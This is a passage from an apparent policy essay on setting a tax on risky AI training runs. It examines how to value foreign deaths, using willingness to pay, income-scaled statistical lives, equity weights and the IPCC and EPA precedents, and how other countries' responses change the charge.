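Even an open vote does not settle how much a government can take from its own citizens for the sake of others. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not be guided by arguments from the far future, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. A global count can raise the same worry, depending on the value it gives each death. The most Americans could lose on a single base-case run is the difference between the domestic and global charges, which is $9.9 billion if the value of foreign deaths is scaled to income and $78.6 billion if every death is given the US value.

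## Counting what residents would pay to protect foreigners

A government could also value a foreign death at the amount its own residents would pay to prevent it. If Americans would together pay $500,000 to save a stranger abroad, her death would add $500,000 to the charge, or 5 per cent of the $10 million that an American death adds. Gayer and Viscusi accept giving foreign deaths partial weight for this reason. The government would still answer only to its own people, because it would be counting their loss.

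### Concern for foreigners as a domestic loss

Dana (2010), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, argues that American cost-benefit analysts break their own rules when they leave out what residents would pay to protect foreigners. Analysts don't usually judge what people want. They count what people will pay for expensive trainers or oversized cars. Many Americans would also pay something to keep people abroad from dying in floods, or to keep Venice from sinking even if they never plan to go there. An analyst who ignores that willingness to pay values it at zero, which Dana considers a mistake even in a strictly domestic count.

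Residents who would pay to protect foreigners suffer a loss when foreigners die, even if the disaster stays entirely in its own region and causes no spillovers such as war or lost trade. This is a reason to tax a run that endangers only foreigners, even under a domestic count.

The legal scholars Posner and Sunstein (2017) take a similar view in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*. They want agencies to include foreigners "in a derivative fashion", to the extent that Americans care about them, whether or not the agencies also count foreigners directly. Dana reports that they had earlier suggested leaving out what Americans would pay to protect foreigners, because the amount was probably small and hard to estimate. They admit that the method is an odd way to think about morality. In one of their examples, a man called John is willing to pay to protect dolphins, and the analysis includes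 the amount he would pay even though the law is meant to protect the dolphins, not him. A tax built this way would count the death of a woman in Malawi only to the extent that Americans cared about it.

Arden Rowell and Lesley Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, propose domestic willingness to pay as the best default method. They first looked at what American officials already do, hoping to find working principles, but Rowell (2015), in *Conclusions on the Symposium on Foreign Life Valuation*, says they found none. Most domestic regulators value foreign lives at zero, while the military values the foreign fighters it has wounded as highly as Americans. Disaster aid and tort damages fall in between. Officials in one field showed no sign of knowing what those in another did. Rowell has separately argued that agencies need authority from Congress to count foreigners.

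### How a small weight changes the charge

In the base case, 340 of the expected deaths are American and 7,860 are foreign. If w is the weight on a foreign death and every death starts from the US value, the charge is:

C = $3.4 billion + w × $78.6 billion

The table also gives the charge for the regional disaster, which would kill 10 million people in a low-income region.

| Weight on a foreign death | Value per foreign death | Base-case charge | Foreign share of the charge | Payment per American to remove the foreign risk | Charge for the regional disaster |
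|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | $3.4 billion | 0% | nothing | nothing |
| 1% | $100,000 | $4.2 billion | 19% | $2.31 | $1 million |
| 4.3% | $433,000 | $6.8 billion | 50% | $10.00 | $4.3 million |
| 5% | $500,000 | $7.3 billion | 54% | $11.56 | $5 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $19.1 billion | 82% | $46.24 | $20 million |

Foreign deaths make up half the charge when the weight on each one equals the number of Americans divided by the number of foreigners, or about 4.3 per cent. This halfway weight does not depend on the probability of the catastrophe or the value of a statistical life. At that weight, the average American would pay $10 to remove the risk to herself and another $10 to remove the risk to everyone abroad. The halfway weight is about 0.9 per cent for Britain and 22 per cent for India. In a small country, even slight concern for foreigners would make foreign deaths more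 than half of the charge.

Calculating the payment per American is a useful check on weights that sound modest. A weight of 20 per cent implies that the average American would pay more than four times as much for foreigners' safety as for her own. Some people would pay that much, but it is hard to believe that the average American would.

### What Americans say they would give

Dana tried to measure the concern with two internet surveys. In the heatwave survey, he told about 400 people that several thousand residents of an unnamed city would probably die unless a reputable charity raised the last of the money to move them somewhere cooler. Each person read about only one city, in the United States, Europe, Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America, and chose a contribution from brackets ranging from "less than $1" to "more than $5,000". The flood survey, of about 270 people, described historic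 cities whose residents would escape, so it measured concern for places rather than lives.

The American city drew the highest average contribution in both surveys, but most differences were small. At least 65 per cent of respondents offered $1 or more in every version. In the heatwave survey, the American average differed significantly only from the Latin American one, by 0.77 on a seven-point scale. Dana concludes that Americans value foreign and American lives about equally, but his data can't support that conclusion. Only about 80 people answered each version, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference, and almost 90 per cent of the respondents were white.

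He also offers a cautious limit, which he calls possibly crude. The typical foreign answer was no lower than the $1 to $10 bracket, and the typical American answer was close to the next bracket, which ended at $50. An American life could therefore be worth at most 50 foreign lives, which would give a foreign life a weight of at least 2 per cent. But the two brackets nearly meet at $10, so the same answers are also consistent with almost equal values.

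Neither ratio is the weight a tax needs, because Dana compared what people give to strangers at home with what they give to strangers abroad, while the $10 million VSL reflects what people pay for their own safety. Someone who would give $5 to either city values the two groups of strangers equally but may value both far below herself.

If every American gave $5 to save 3,000 people, the total would be $1.7 billion, or about $570,000 a life, which converts roughly to a weight of nearly 6 per cent. At $1 each the weight is about 1 per cent, and at $10 it is 11 per cent. These weights depend on the number of lives in the survey question, and critics of such surveys have found that answers often barely change with the size of the harm. If people would give the same $5 to save 30,000 people, the weight falls to 0.6 per cent.

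Asking about one cause at a time also inflates the answers. Posner and Sunstein point out that someone who offers $5 for each of 1,000 good causes has promised $5,000, which she may not have. Kimball-Stanley (2018), in *The "Relationship Premium"*, cautions that no study of behaviour backs up Dana's results. But he asks whether a government should treat people's failure to live up to their stated values as proof that they don't hold them.

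### What Americans actually give

Foreign aid is one measure of what Americans actually pay to help foreigners. Dana cites an estimate by the economist Wojciech Kopczuk and colleagues that American aid implies a foreign life is worth one-eighth of an American one. In the base case, that weight gives a charge of $13.2 billion, which is coincidentally almost the same as the charge from the income-scaled global count. The estimate draws on development and humanitarian aid generally, much of which goes to purposes other than preventing deaths. Dana suggests that some military spending might belong in it too, such as the billions that Congress appropriated for operations in Kosovo.

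Dividing aid by the number of lives it saves would give the average cost of saving a life, not the most that donors would pay to save one. If Congress funds a vaccine programme that saves a life for every $5,000, its members have shown that they value the life at $5,000 or more, but not how much more. If they leave a similar programme unfunded, they may value a life below $5,000, or they may doubt that the money would reach the clinics. Dana thinks giving understates concern because donors worry about corruption and hope that someone else will pay, and many know little about deaths abroad. He cites a 2001 report that Americans overestimated the share of the federal budget going to aid by a factor of 20 or more.

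Charitable giving also limits how much weight foreign deaths can plausibly get. Posner and Sunstein put American donations at about 2 per cent of national output, which today would be roughly $1,900 a head for all causes. A 1 per cent weight implies that Americans would pay $2.31 a head to protect foreigners from one training run, which is well below that total. But a thousand such runs in a year would imply $2,310 a head, more than Americans give to all causes.

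### What the military pays when it kills civilians

The United States also pays some families of foreigners whom its forces kill. *Military Operations* (2007), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the rules in Iraq and Afghanistan. To express sympathy without admitting liability, commanders could pay up to $2,500 for a death in combat in Iraq, and about $2,336 under one scheme in Afghanistan. For deaths outside combat, such as traffic accidents, a separate law allowed claims generally up to $100,000. That ceiling corresponds to the 1 per cent weight in the table. The $2,500 payment corresponds to a weight of 0.025 per cent, which would add only $20 million to the $3.4 billion domestic charge.

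These sums are weak evidence of how much Americans would pay to avoid killing someone. Gregory (2020) argues in *The costs of war* that strategy shaped the condolence programme more than morality did, as commanders came to see how civilian deaths harmed their own side. Payments also depended on the victim's earning potential, and according to an account in The Intercept (2015), the payment for an Afghan girl would probably be much smaller than for a boy. Payments are also made after the death, when no amount can prevent it. The cost of extra surveillance before a strike, or of calling a strike off, would be better evidence, but it is hard to separate from the rest of a military budget.

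The payments have since nearly stopped. CIVIC's *Reference Guide*, from a group that campaigns for civilians in war, reports that Congress authorises $3 million a year for them worldwide. The Pentagon made none in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, according to Common Dreams. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, reported that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025. Hiru News' *Department of War report acknowledges hundreds of civilian casualties in 2025 airstrikes* says officials judged payments "not appropriate" for any victims in Yemen, where nearly all the deaths occurred. At $2,500 each, paying for all 153 deaths would have cost $382,500, about an eighth of the yearly allowance. The lack of payments doesn't show that Americans value foreign lives at zero, because voters didn't make the decision and few know about it.

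The published evidence therefore supports weights on foreign deaths from 0.025 to 12.5 per cent, a 500-fold range. Across that range, the base-case charge rises only from about $3.4 billion to $13.2 billion, because American deaths count in full at any weight. The regional disaster involves no American deaths, so its charge rises in proportion to the weight, from $25,000 to $12.5 million.

### Rescuing people and not killing them

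Dana asked people what they would pay to rescue strangers from a heatwave that nobody had caused, but an AI developer would be putting strangers in danger for profit. Most people take the duty not to kill more seriously than the duty to rescue, so the survey answers probably understate what Americans would pay to stop an American company from endangering the same city. The philosopher Colleen Murphy raised this problem in a symposium on the proposal. According to Rowell and Wexler's summary, she asked whether willingness to pay reflects the moral differences between the duties people owe each other.

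A better measure would be what people pay to avoid contributing to harm. Posner and Sunstein imagine a customer who pays $420 for a phone free of minerals that finance atrocities, when an identical phone without that guarantee costs $400. The extra $20 is what she pays to avoid contributing to the atrocities. Researchers could similarly ask Americans how much more they would pay for an AI service whose developer had halved the risk to people abroad.

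What Americans would pay to protect foreigners may be a fair guide to how much they should give to strangers, but it is a poor guide to what they owe people they put at risk, even if it could be measured perfectly. Asking Americans what they would pay assumes that the developer may endanger foreigners unless someone buys their safety. If people in Malawi have a right not to face the risk, the relevant sum is what they would accept to face it, which doesn't depend on Americans' generosity.

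The method would also build residents' prejudices into the tax. Respondents in Dana's heatwave survey offered significantly more for the European city than for the Latin American one. A tax based on their answers would charge a developer less for endangering Peru than for endangering Portugal. Posner and Sunstein would exclude cruel preferences and those that offend the Constitution, such as a taste for racial segregation. Giving everyone abroad the same weight would avoid most of the problem, though the tax would no longer reflect exactly what residents would pay.

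### Counting altruism twice

Economists worry that an analysis counts a person's interests twice if it also includes other people's concern for that person. Posner and Sunstein quote an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A city is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the city counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from his admirers'. According to a Justice Department analysis that Kimball-Stanley describes, White House policy was to leave altruism out of cost-benefit analysis for fear of double counting.

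The double-counting objection does not apply to the charges in the table. A domestic count gives no weight to what foreigners would pay for their own safety, so Americans' concern for them is counted only once. Dana makes this point, and Posner and Sunstein agree. The objection does apply if a government adds Americans' concern to a full global count. The $82 billion charge already values every foreign death at $10 million, and a 5 per cent supplement would raise it to about $86 billion. Posner and Sunstein doubt that even this is double counting, since the swimmer and the admirer each have their own preference. They acknowledge that, if they are right, a global count would also have to include foreigners' concern for Americans.

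Some altruists want foreigners to be safe, whatever the foreigners themselves would choose. Others want foreigners to have good lives by the foreigners' own standards, and would also regret the cheap medicines that foreigners lose when a developer drops a run. For this second group, the weight should apply to the foreigners' net loss and not to the deaths alone.

If the charge counts Americans' concern for foreigners, it should also count their concern for each other, which raises the American part of the charge. People care about their fellow citizens, and most care far more about their families. Posner and Sunstein argue that the official VSL is a lower bound because it leaves this concern out. Counting Americans' concern for Malawians but not for their own children would exaggerate the relative weight of foreigners. However, counting both raises the double-counting worry again, because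 the charge already includes the children's deaths at full value.

### Whether officials could make it work

In *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives* (2015), the legal scholar Masur replied to Rowell and Wexler that even their modest proposal might be unworkable. He noted that American agencies had not agreed on one value for American lives, and that foreign lives raise harder questions. In war, he argued, a government may reasonably distinguish civilians from fighters and allies from enemies. In climate policy, he thought the best value is whichever one leads other countries to act, and nobody can know in advance whether that is zero, full value or something between. He expected officials to keep deciding case by case.

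Some of this matters less for a tax on AI risk. Congress would need one weight for one hazard, and Rowell and Wexler don't insist on the same weight in every field. Masur's climate example describes an agency trying to do the most good worldwide, whereas willingness to pay measures only what Americans want. His point about other countries still complicates that measurement, because people may offer more when they expect others to contribute. Partly to deal with this, Dana told his respondents that the charity had already raised much of the money, and a survey about AI would have to say what other governments were doing.

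Masur also doubts that governments should always publish these values, since a negotiator may gain by keeping them secret. He concedes that secrecy would probably fail, because foreigners would assume that a hidden value was low. A tax rate is public anyway. Foreign governments might resent a published weight of 5 per cent on their citizens' lives, but counting only domestic deaths gives those lives no weight.

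## Valuing foreign deaths by income or at one figure

A government that counts foreigners in their own right, and not only through its residents' concern for them, must set a dollar value on each foreign death. In the base case, the charge is $13.3 billion if that value scales with national income and $82 billion if every death is valued at the US figure of $10 million. The two methods differ most for the poorest countries. The World Bank put income per head in 2015 at $340 in Malawi and $55,980 in the United States, at market exchange rates. With an income elasticity of 1, a Malawian death adds about $61,000 to the charge, and an American death adds 165 times as much.

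### What people would pay for their own safety

The case for adjusting the VSL by income starts from the fact that it measures how much of their own money people would give up for a little more safety. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, think it would be nonsensical to expect people with very different incomes to give up the same amount. At the Department of Transportation's value for 2015, the average American would pay $960 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, or about 1.7 per cent of a year's income. For the average Malawian, $960 was nearly three years' income at market rates, or about ten months' at purchasing power parity (PPP). Hardly anyone with that income would spend so much to remove so small a risk, because they also have to buy food.

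A government that ignores how the value of a statistical life (VSL) varies with income can hurt the people it means to protect. Sunstein's *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2023) gives an example in which the government requires safer cars and buyers bear the whole cost. Poor buyers have a VSL of $1 million, but the government uses the national average of $10 million. Removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $10 to them, and the rule can make them pay $100. If Malawi's government used the American VSL for its own road rules, it would make nearly everyone in the country pay more for safety than it is worth to them.

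Income adjustment can also be defended when a rich company pays the tax. Suppose a training run with the base-case risk would earn its American owners $50 billion. A charge of $82 billion would stop it. But the average Indian would give up only about 30 cents to avoid her share of the risk, and the average Malawian about 6 cents. If the developer paid everyone abroad what avoiding the risk was worth to them, it would pay $9.9 billion. Foreigners would be no worse off by their own valuation, and Americans would still be $36.7 billion ahead after accounting for their own risk. The higher charge would protect people from a risk they might have accepted for a small payment.

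The weak point is that nobody has proposed making the payment, and delivering 6 cents to each Malawian would cost far more than 6 cents. If the run goes ahead without compensation, people abroad bear the risk and may get nothing in return.

The studies behind these sums also measure what people would pay to avoid a risk, which is limited by their income, rather than the compensation they would accept to face it, which is not. Robinson and colleagues leave out surveys about compensation because researchers generally trust them less and don't understand why the answers differ so much from willingness to pay. For a risk as small as one in a million, standard theory predicts that the two sums will be close. Leaving out compensation is therefore a reason to set foreign values somewhat above what people would pay, but not as high as the American figure.

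### How quickly the value falls with income

Few researchers have measured the VSL in poor countries, so analysts usually start from an American or European value and scale it down. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated how much the VSL changes with income. They collected 953 VSL estimates from 68 studies that compare wages with the risk of death at work. The United States supplied 763 of the estimates, and 13 other countries supplied 190. To find the elasticity, they related the logarithm of each estimate to the logarithm of the workers' average income. They also controlled for each estimate's precision, because researchers and journals tend to hold back implausibly low values.

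The elasticity was estimated at 0.52 for the United States and 1.10 elsewhere (95 per cent interval 0.96 to 1.25). Viscusi and Masterman recommend using 1.0 to transfer values between countries, since it is simple and falls within that interval. Starting from $9.6 million for an American, this gives an average of $107,000 in low-income countries and $45,000 in Burundi, the lowest of the 189 countries they list. With the American elasticity instead, the low-income average would be $931,000.

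This is thin evidence about poor countries, since India and Pakistan were the only ones in the sample. The regression also gives each article its own baseline, so the elasticity comes from income differences within articles, mostly among workers in one country, and hardly at all from differences between countries. Comparing the raw averages would have given an absurd result, because the foreign estimates averaged $15.6 million and the American ones $13.0 million, although the foreign workers earned less. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to poor data on workplace deaths and a habit among foreign researchers of treating American results as the norm.

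Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, later repeated the exercise with surveys that ask people directly what they would pay. They found an average elasticity of 0.94 to 1.05, which fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 after they controlled for other differences. The elasticity was about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones, which fits the wage evidence reasonably well.

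Robinson and colleagues looked for direct evidence and arrived at a higher elasticity. They searched for studies in the 172 countries that the World Bank had classed as low- or middle-income at some point in 20 years. They found 26 that met their criteria, from 15 countries, none of which is still low-income. They set aside 12 with implausible results and calculated the elasticity that would connect each remaining estimate to the American VSL. The elasticities ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5.

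That result comes partly from how studies were excluded. Robinson and colleagues dropped any study whose VSL was a larger multiple of national income than the American VSL is of American income, on the reasonable ground that poorer people are unlikely to spend a larger share of their income on safety. But an elasticity below 1 means that the multiple rises as income falls, so the rule removed every estimate that could have produced such an elasticity. They also found no clear relationship between the VSL and income across the studies, and warn that the people surveyed were often much richer or poorer than their country's average.

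They also excluded VSLs below 20 years of income, because a VSL should at least cover what a person expects to earn. With the market-exchange-rate incomes used earlier for the five country groups, any elasticity above about 1.35 puts the low-income group's VSL below that floor. At PPP the limit is about 1.46. An elasticity close to 1 is therefore defensible for middle-income countries, and anything between 1 and 1.4 seems possible for the poorest, where the choice rests almost entirely on extrapolation.

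Foreign values also depend on the starting VSL. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, recommended a survey-based VSL equal to 98 years of income per head, while American agencies use roughly 160 years. Starting from the OECD's ratio would lower every foreign value by about 40 per cent at an elasticity of 1.

### Whether the victim's ability to pay matters

Supporters of one figure answer that an American developer creates the danger and pays the tax, so it doesn't matter what the Malawian could afford. Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion for some domestic policies. In another of his examples, the government protects construction workers whose own VSL is $2 million, again using a figure of $10 million, and wealthier people bear the cost. The workers can only gain, as long as they don't lose jobs or pay as a result. In his account, whether a single value helps the poor depends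 on who bears the cost and who gets the safety. A poor group that paid 49 per cent of an $800 million cost and received 2 per cent of $1 billion in benefits would be $372 million worse off.

People in poor countries are in much the same position as the construction workers. They would pay almost none of an American AI tax and would receive most of the safety. But they could lose something useful if a high charge stopped a run that would have provided it.

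American agencies already use the same VSL for rich and poor Americans. In *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, the law professor Daniel Hemel (2022) examined how this choice affects who gains and who loses from a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. When he let the VSL rise with income, using the income elasticity from the Department of Transportation's guidance, lower-income groups lost from the rule and higher-income groups gained. When he gave everyone the same VSL, the result reversed.

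Hemel would nevertheless keep the single value for practical reasons. He thinks that assigning poor people's lives a lower figure sends a damaging message, that tailoring values to income requires a lot of information, and that agencies are limited in what they can do well. For foreign deaths, the information argument is weak because national incomes are easy to look up, but the message is at least as damaging. A government can help its own poor through income tax and benefits, which many economists prefer to adjusting regulations, but no such system redistributes between Americans and Malawians.

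A defender of income adjustment can reply that a state owes its citizens equal treatment and owes foreigners less. That may be right, but it supports giving every foreigner the same reduced weight, as in the previous section. Scaling by income instead counts a Swiss death far above a Bangladeshi one, although neither victim is American. Viscusi and Masterman value a death in Bermuda at $18.3 million, nearly twice the American value.

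### How EPA valued deaths abroad in 2023

EPA had to choose between these positions when it raised its estimate of the social cost of carbon to $190 a tonne. Deaths accounted for more than half of the damage. The agency scaled the American VSL in proportion to each country's income per head (an elasticity of 1), so one Swiss death counted about as much as 20 Bangladeshi deaths. EPA stressed that these figures reflect what an average resident would pay for safety and are not a judgment of people's worth.

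Its justification for adding them together was the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the two economists who proposed it in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. The $50 billion run passes easily. Critics reply that compensation doesn't help the losers if nobody pays it, and that the test has logical faults. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass.

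EPA also departs from the willingness-to-pay test within the United States. Poor Americans would pay less than rich ones to reduce their risk of death, yet the agency values all American deaths equally. The White House budget office acknowledged in 2023 that this amounts to giving extra weight to poorer Americans' money. EPA gave this extra weight to poor Americans but not to poorer people in countries such as Bangladesh.

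In their comments on the draft, Fraas and colleagues call the charge that EPA devalued foreign lives unwarranted, because a country's income shapes its spending priorities. They also make a strong argument that analysts should value deaths on the same basis as other losses. EPA counted lost income in Bangladesh at its dollar amount. If it had counted each Bangladeshi death at $10 million, a policy that saved one life there at the cost of $9 million in lost harvests would have passed a cost-benefit test, although Bangladeshis would almost certainly reject it.

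Fraas and colleagues would extend the same principle to discounting. EPA derived one rate from US Treasury notes and applied it worldwide, but governments in many low-income countries use 12 to 15 per cent. For a catastrophe ten years away, discounting at 12 per cent instead of 2 per cent would cut the value of a foreign death by a further 61 per cent. These high rates largely reflect how hard it is to borrow in poor countries, so they are weak evidence of how much people there want to be alive in ten years.

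### The dispute over the 1995 climate assessment

The governments of poorer countries had rejected income-based values nearly 30 years earlier, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, was preparing its second assessment. Fred Pearce (1995) reported in the New Scientist article *Global row over value of human life* that economists writing the chapter on damage valued lives at between $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. Drafts seen by The Independent in 1995 included an acknowledgment that the calculations were "controversial" and "reflect discrimination against the less well off".

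India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other ministers that the figures were "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva in July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere vetoed the chapter's summary. They wanted a common value, preferably the higher one. Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner at the Global Commons Institute in London, argued that the low values also tilted the conclusion against cutting emissions. By his account, the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of world output, and preventing it would cost more than 2 per cent.

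David Pearce, an economist at University College London who co-wrote the chapter, told the magazine, "We won't be revising it." He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said that the IPCC hadn't asked for one and that there was no scientific basis for valuing every life at the higher level. According to the Indian magazine Down To Earth, Richard Tol, another of the chapter's authors, told critics that the panel's task was to review the literature, which was "largely silent".

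David Pearce also said that averaging the values would hardly change the overall results. That is exactly right for a disaster that kills everyone, as in the base case, but much less accurate when most of the people killed are poor, as the IPCC expected with climate change.

Meyer also pointed out that the valuations assumed poor countries would stay poor, while the projections of their emissions assumed they would grow. The same problem applies to AI. Suppose a training run today creates a risk of catastrophe in ten years, and income per head grows by 6 per cent a year in India and 1.5 per cent in the United States. At an elasticity of 1, the value of an Indian death would rise by 54 per cent relative to an American one. A tax office that scales the value of deaths by income should therefore use the incomes it expects people to have when the disaster would occur.

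The economists left their chapter unchanged, and governments amended the summary. The chapter had noted that a policymaker could give more weight to poor people's money when adding up the damage, which would make lives count equally. The economists had not done this themselves, and much of the argument was about that step. In its next assessment, in 2001, the IPCC recommended using the same value of life for every country.

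### How equity weights lead to one figure

Applying equity weights, which count a dollar for more in poorer hands, to income-adjusted values connects the two positions.

Write h for the income elasticity of the VSL, y for income per head, and V_US for the American value. Before weighting, a death in country i is worth:

Vᵢ = V_US × (yᵢ ÷ y_US)^h

Now suppose that the value of an extra dollar falls by e per cent when income rises by one per cent. If a dollar in American hands counts as one dollar, a dollar in country i gets this weight:

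wᵢ = (y_US ÷ yᵢ)^e

Multiplying the two gives the weighted value:

wᵢ × Vᵢ = V_US × (yᵢ ÷ y_US)^(h − e)

If h equals e, the exponent is zero and every death has the value V_US, wherever it occurs. If e is zero, a dollar counts the same regardless of who has it, and the formula gives the income-adjusted value that EPA used.

A person's VSL is roughly how much she values staying alive, divided by how much she values an extra dollar. If being alive is worth the same to everyone, the VSL rises with income only because an extra dollar matters less to the rich, and so the exponents h and e are equal. The low Malawian value then reflects how badly Malawians need money, and weighting corrects for that. If h is larger than e, the formula implies that richer people also get more out of life.

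The White House's short-lived 2023 version of Circular A-4 gave 1.4 as a reasonable exponent for income weights. Officials meant it for comparing Americans with each other, but it can also be applied between countries. In 2015, income per head at purchasing power parity (PPP) was $1,120 in Malawi and $57,900 in the United States. PPP is the better basis because the weight depends on what money can buy. With an exponent of 1.4, a dollar for the average Malawian counts as much as about $250 for the average American.

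| Income elasticity of the VSL (h) | Value of a Malawian death before weighting | Value after weighting, e = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $193,000 | $48 million |
| 1.4 | $40,000 | $10 million |
| 1.5 | $27,000 | $6.7 million |

The first row combines EPA's elasticity with the circular's exponent and counts a Malawian death at almost five times an American one. Few people would defend that result, which implies that being alive is worth nearly five times as much to the average Malawian as to the average American. The same combination gives a base-case charge of about $170 billion, twice the charge at the US figure. Either the elasticity for very poor countries is well above 1 or the exponent of 1.4 is too high for comparing incomes this far apart. A government that uses weights should choose h and e together. If it accepts that lives matter equally, it can skip both and use one figure for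 every death.

Because lives differ in length, some economists and philosophers would rather value each year of life equally than each life. The IPCC's 2014 assessment suggested giving a year of life in good health the same value everywhere. Under this approach, the average death in a poor country could count for more than one in a rich country, because poor countries have much younger populations, even though people there die younger. The median age is about 18 in Malawi and 39 in the United States, so if everyone died at once, the average Malawian would probably lose more years than the average American.

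### Which single figure

Weights determine the relative value of deaths but not the dollar value of each one. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages*, in the 2001 assessment, describes a proof that applying an average value to every country is the same as using weights with an exponent of 1. That method gives $1.62 million a death in the base case, while the formula above, with both exponents at 1, gives $10 million. The ratios between countries are identical. The totals differ only because the IPCC's method counts a dollar at face value for someone with the world's average income, while the formula does so for an average American.

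The choice should depend on whose money the government compares with the deaths. When a tax stops a run, most of the lost profit would have gone to Americans and other rich shareholders, to whom a dollar matters less than it does to someone with an average world income. That favours the US figure over the world average. The same reasoning would support raising the figure above $10 million for everybody, because shareholders are richer than the average American. But no agency does that, and it would be difficult to defend using a higher value for AI than for road safety. A government that adopted the world average for everyone would also have to count American deaths at $1.62 million or drop the claim to equal treatment.

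### Weighting gains as well as deaths

Using one figure for all deaths can give bad results if the government doesn't adjust the rest of the calculation. Hemel warns that combining a single VSL with extra weight on poor people's dollars can redistribute from poor to rich. Sunstein makes the same point about adding weights to benefits when poor people bear the costs. The average Indian in the earlier example would pay 30 cents to avoid the base-case risk, and the run would save her $1 on medicine. The table calculates her position in four ways, using an exponent and an elasticity of 1, at which her dollar counts as $34.

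| Value of her death | Weight on her money | Risk | Medicine | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income-adjusted | None | −$0.30 | +$1 | +$0.70 |
| US figure | None | −$10 | +$1 | −$9 |
| Income-adjusted | 34 | −$10 | +$34 | +$24 |
| US figure | 34 | −$339 | +$34 | −$305 |

Only the two rows with an income-adjusted value match her own judgment. The second row raises the value of her life but not the value of her medicine. The last row adjusts for her poverty twice, because the US figure already includes the effect of the weight.

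The third row counts her death at the full $10 million and is still consistent with her preference, because it weights the medicine too. It is the only one of the four that treats lives equally without overruling the person at risk. A tax based on it isn't necessarily higher than one based on income-adjusted values. If the unpaid gains abroad are $3.5 billion, as before, and go to people with average Indian incomes, the weight raises them to about $119 billion. That exceeds the $82 billion for deaths, so no tax is due. If the gains go to people in other high-income countries, they count as only about $7 billion, and the tax stays above $70 billion. The tax office would need to know who benefits from each model and how much they earn. Hemel advised agencies against weights because of this kind of burden.

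## How other countries' responses alter the right charge

Every charge worked out so far assumes that when the United States taxes a run, the developer pays or gives up the run, and nobody abroad responds. But other governments might copy the tax, which would make Americans safer too. Developers might also move their work to a country without such a tax, and then the American tax would reduce the risk less than Congress expected, or even increase it. A government has to allow for both responses, whether it counts domestic or global deaths.

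### A charge that other governments copy

A government that cares only about its own residents can still gain by charging the global cost, if that leads other governments to do the same. Howard and Schwartz (2017) make this argument for carbon in *Think Global*. They want American agencies to count worldwide damage partly to encourage other countries to cut emissions, since each tonne cut abroad spares Americans some damage.

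Suppose two countries have 500 million people each. Each has one developer, whose planned training run would earn $7 billion and add a one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills everyone. Each run therefore causes 500 expected deaths in each country. At the US figure of $10 million a death, the harm is $5 billion in each country, or $10 billion in all. A developer would go ahead with its run under the domestic charge of $5 billion but drop it under the global charge of $10 billion. The results below leave out the tax payments, because each developer pays its own government.

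| Charges | Runs that go ahead | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the domestic cost | Both | −$3 billion | −$3 billion |
| Only the first charges the global cost | The second country's | −$5 billion | +$2 billion |
| Both charge the global cost | Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each country earns $7 billion from its own run and bears $5 billion of harm from each of the two runs. Both would be better off if neither went ahead, but whatever the other country does, each is $2 billion better off keeping its own charge low. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Resources describes the choice between domestic and global carbon values the same way. A country can escape it if its choice influences the other's, or if the two face the choice repeatedly and care enough about the future.

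In the example, raising its charge costs the first country $2 billion, and cancelling the other run is worth $5 billion to it. Raising the charge first therefore pays if it makes the other country more than 40 percentage points more likely to follow. If the other country was going to raise its charge anyway, the first country gains nothing by doing the same. If the countries instead set their charges every year, and each responds to a single low charge by keeping its own charge low permanently, cheating with a low charge earns $2 billion once and costs $3 billion in every later year. Cheating then appeals only to a government that values next year's dollar at less than 40 cents.

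A self-interested government can fold the foreign response into its charge:

Charge = D × (1 + r)

Here D is the domestic count and r is the number of equally dangerous runs that stop abroad for each run that stops at home. In the example, r is 1 if the other country follows, which raises the charge from $5 billion to $10 billion. The United States bears a smaller share of the harm, so r would have to be 2.9 to raise its $3.4 billion charge to the income-adjusted global charge of $13.3 billion, and 23 to reach $82 billion, the charge with every death valued at the US figure.

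Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, defended the global carbon value as "in effect like a proxy" for the foreign cuts it would bring. For AI, that proxy would probably far overstate the foreign response. American companies train most of the leading models, so there may not be three comparable foreign runs to stop for each American one, let alone 23.

Howard and Schwartz draw on game theory for several reasons to expect other countries to follow. Players who copy each other's last move do well in repeated games, small coalitions can build trust before others join, and people in experiments turn down offers they think unfair even when refusing costs them money. Howard and Schwartz concede that economists don't agree on which game describes climate talks. One article they cite lists 25 possibilities, and another finds that each has at least one cooperative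 outcome if negotiators look far enough ahead. Whether real negotiators would reach such an outcome remains open.

A country that copies the other side's last move must also be ready to retreat. Michael Greenstone, a former chief economist at the same council, said in 2014 that the United States would probably drop its carbon rules if it learned that China would never cut emissions. A charge fixed in statute would make retreat difficult, so it would give foreign governments no reason to follow. Congress could instead make the charge depend on what other countries do, for example by setting it at $3.4 billion and raising it to $13.3 billion once the other countries with leading developers adopt something similar.

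### What governments did about carbon

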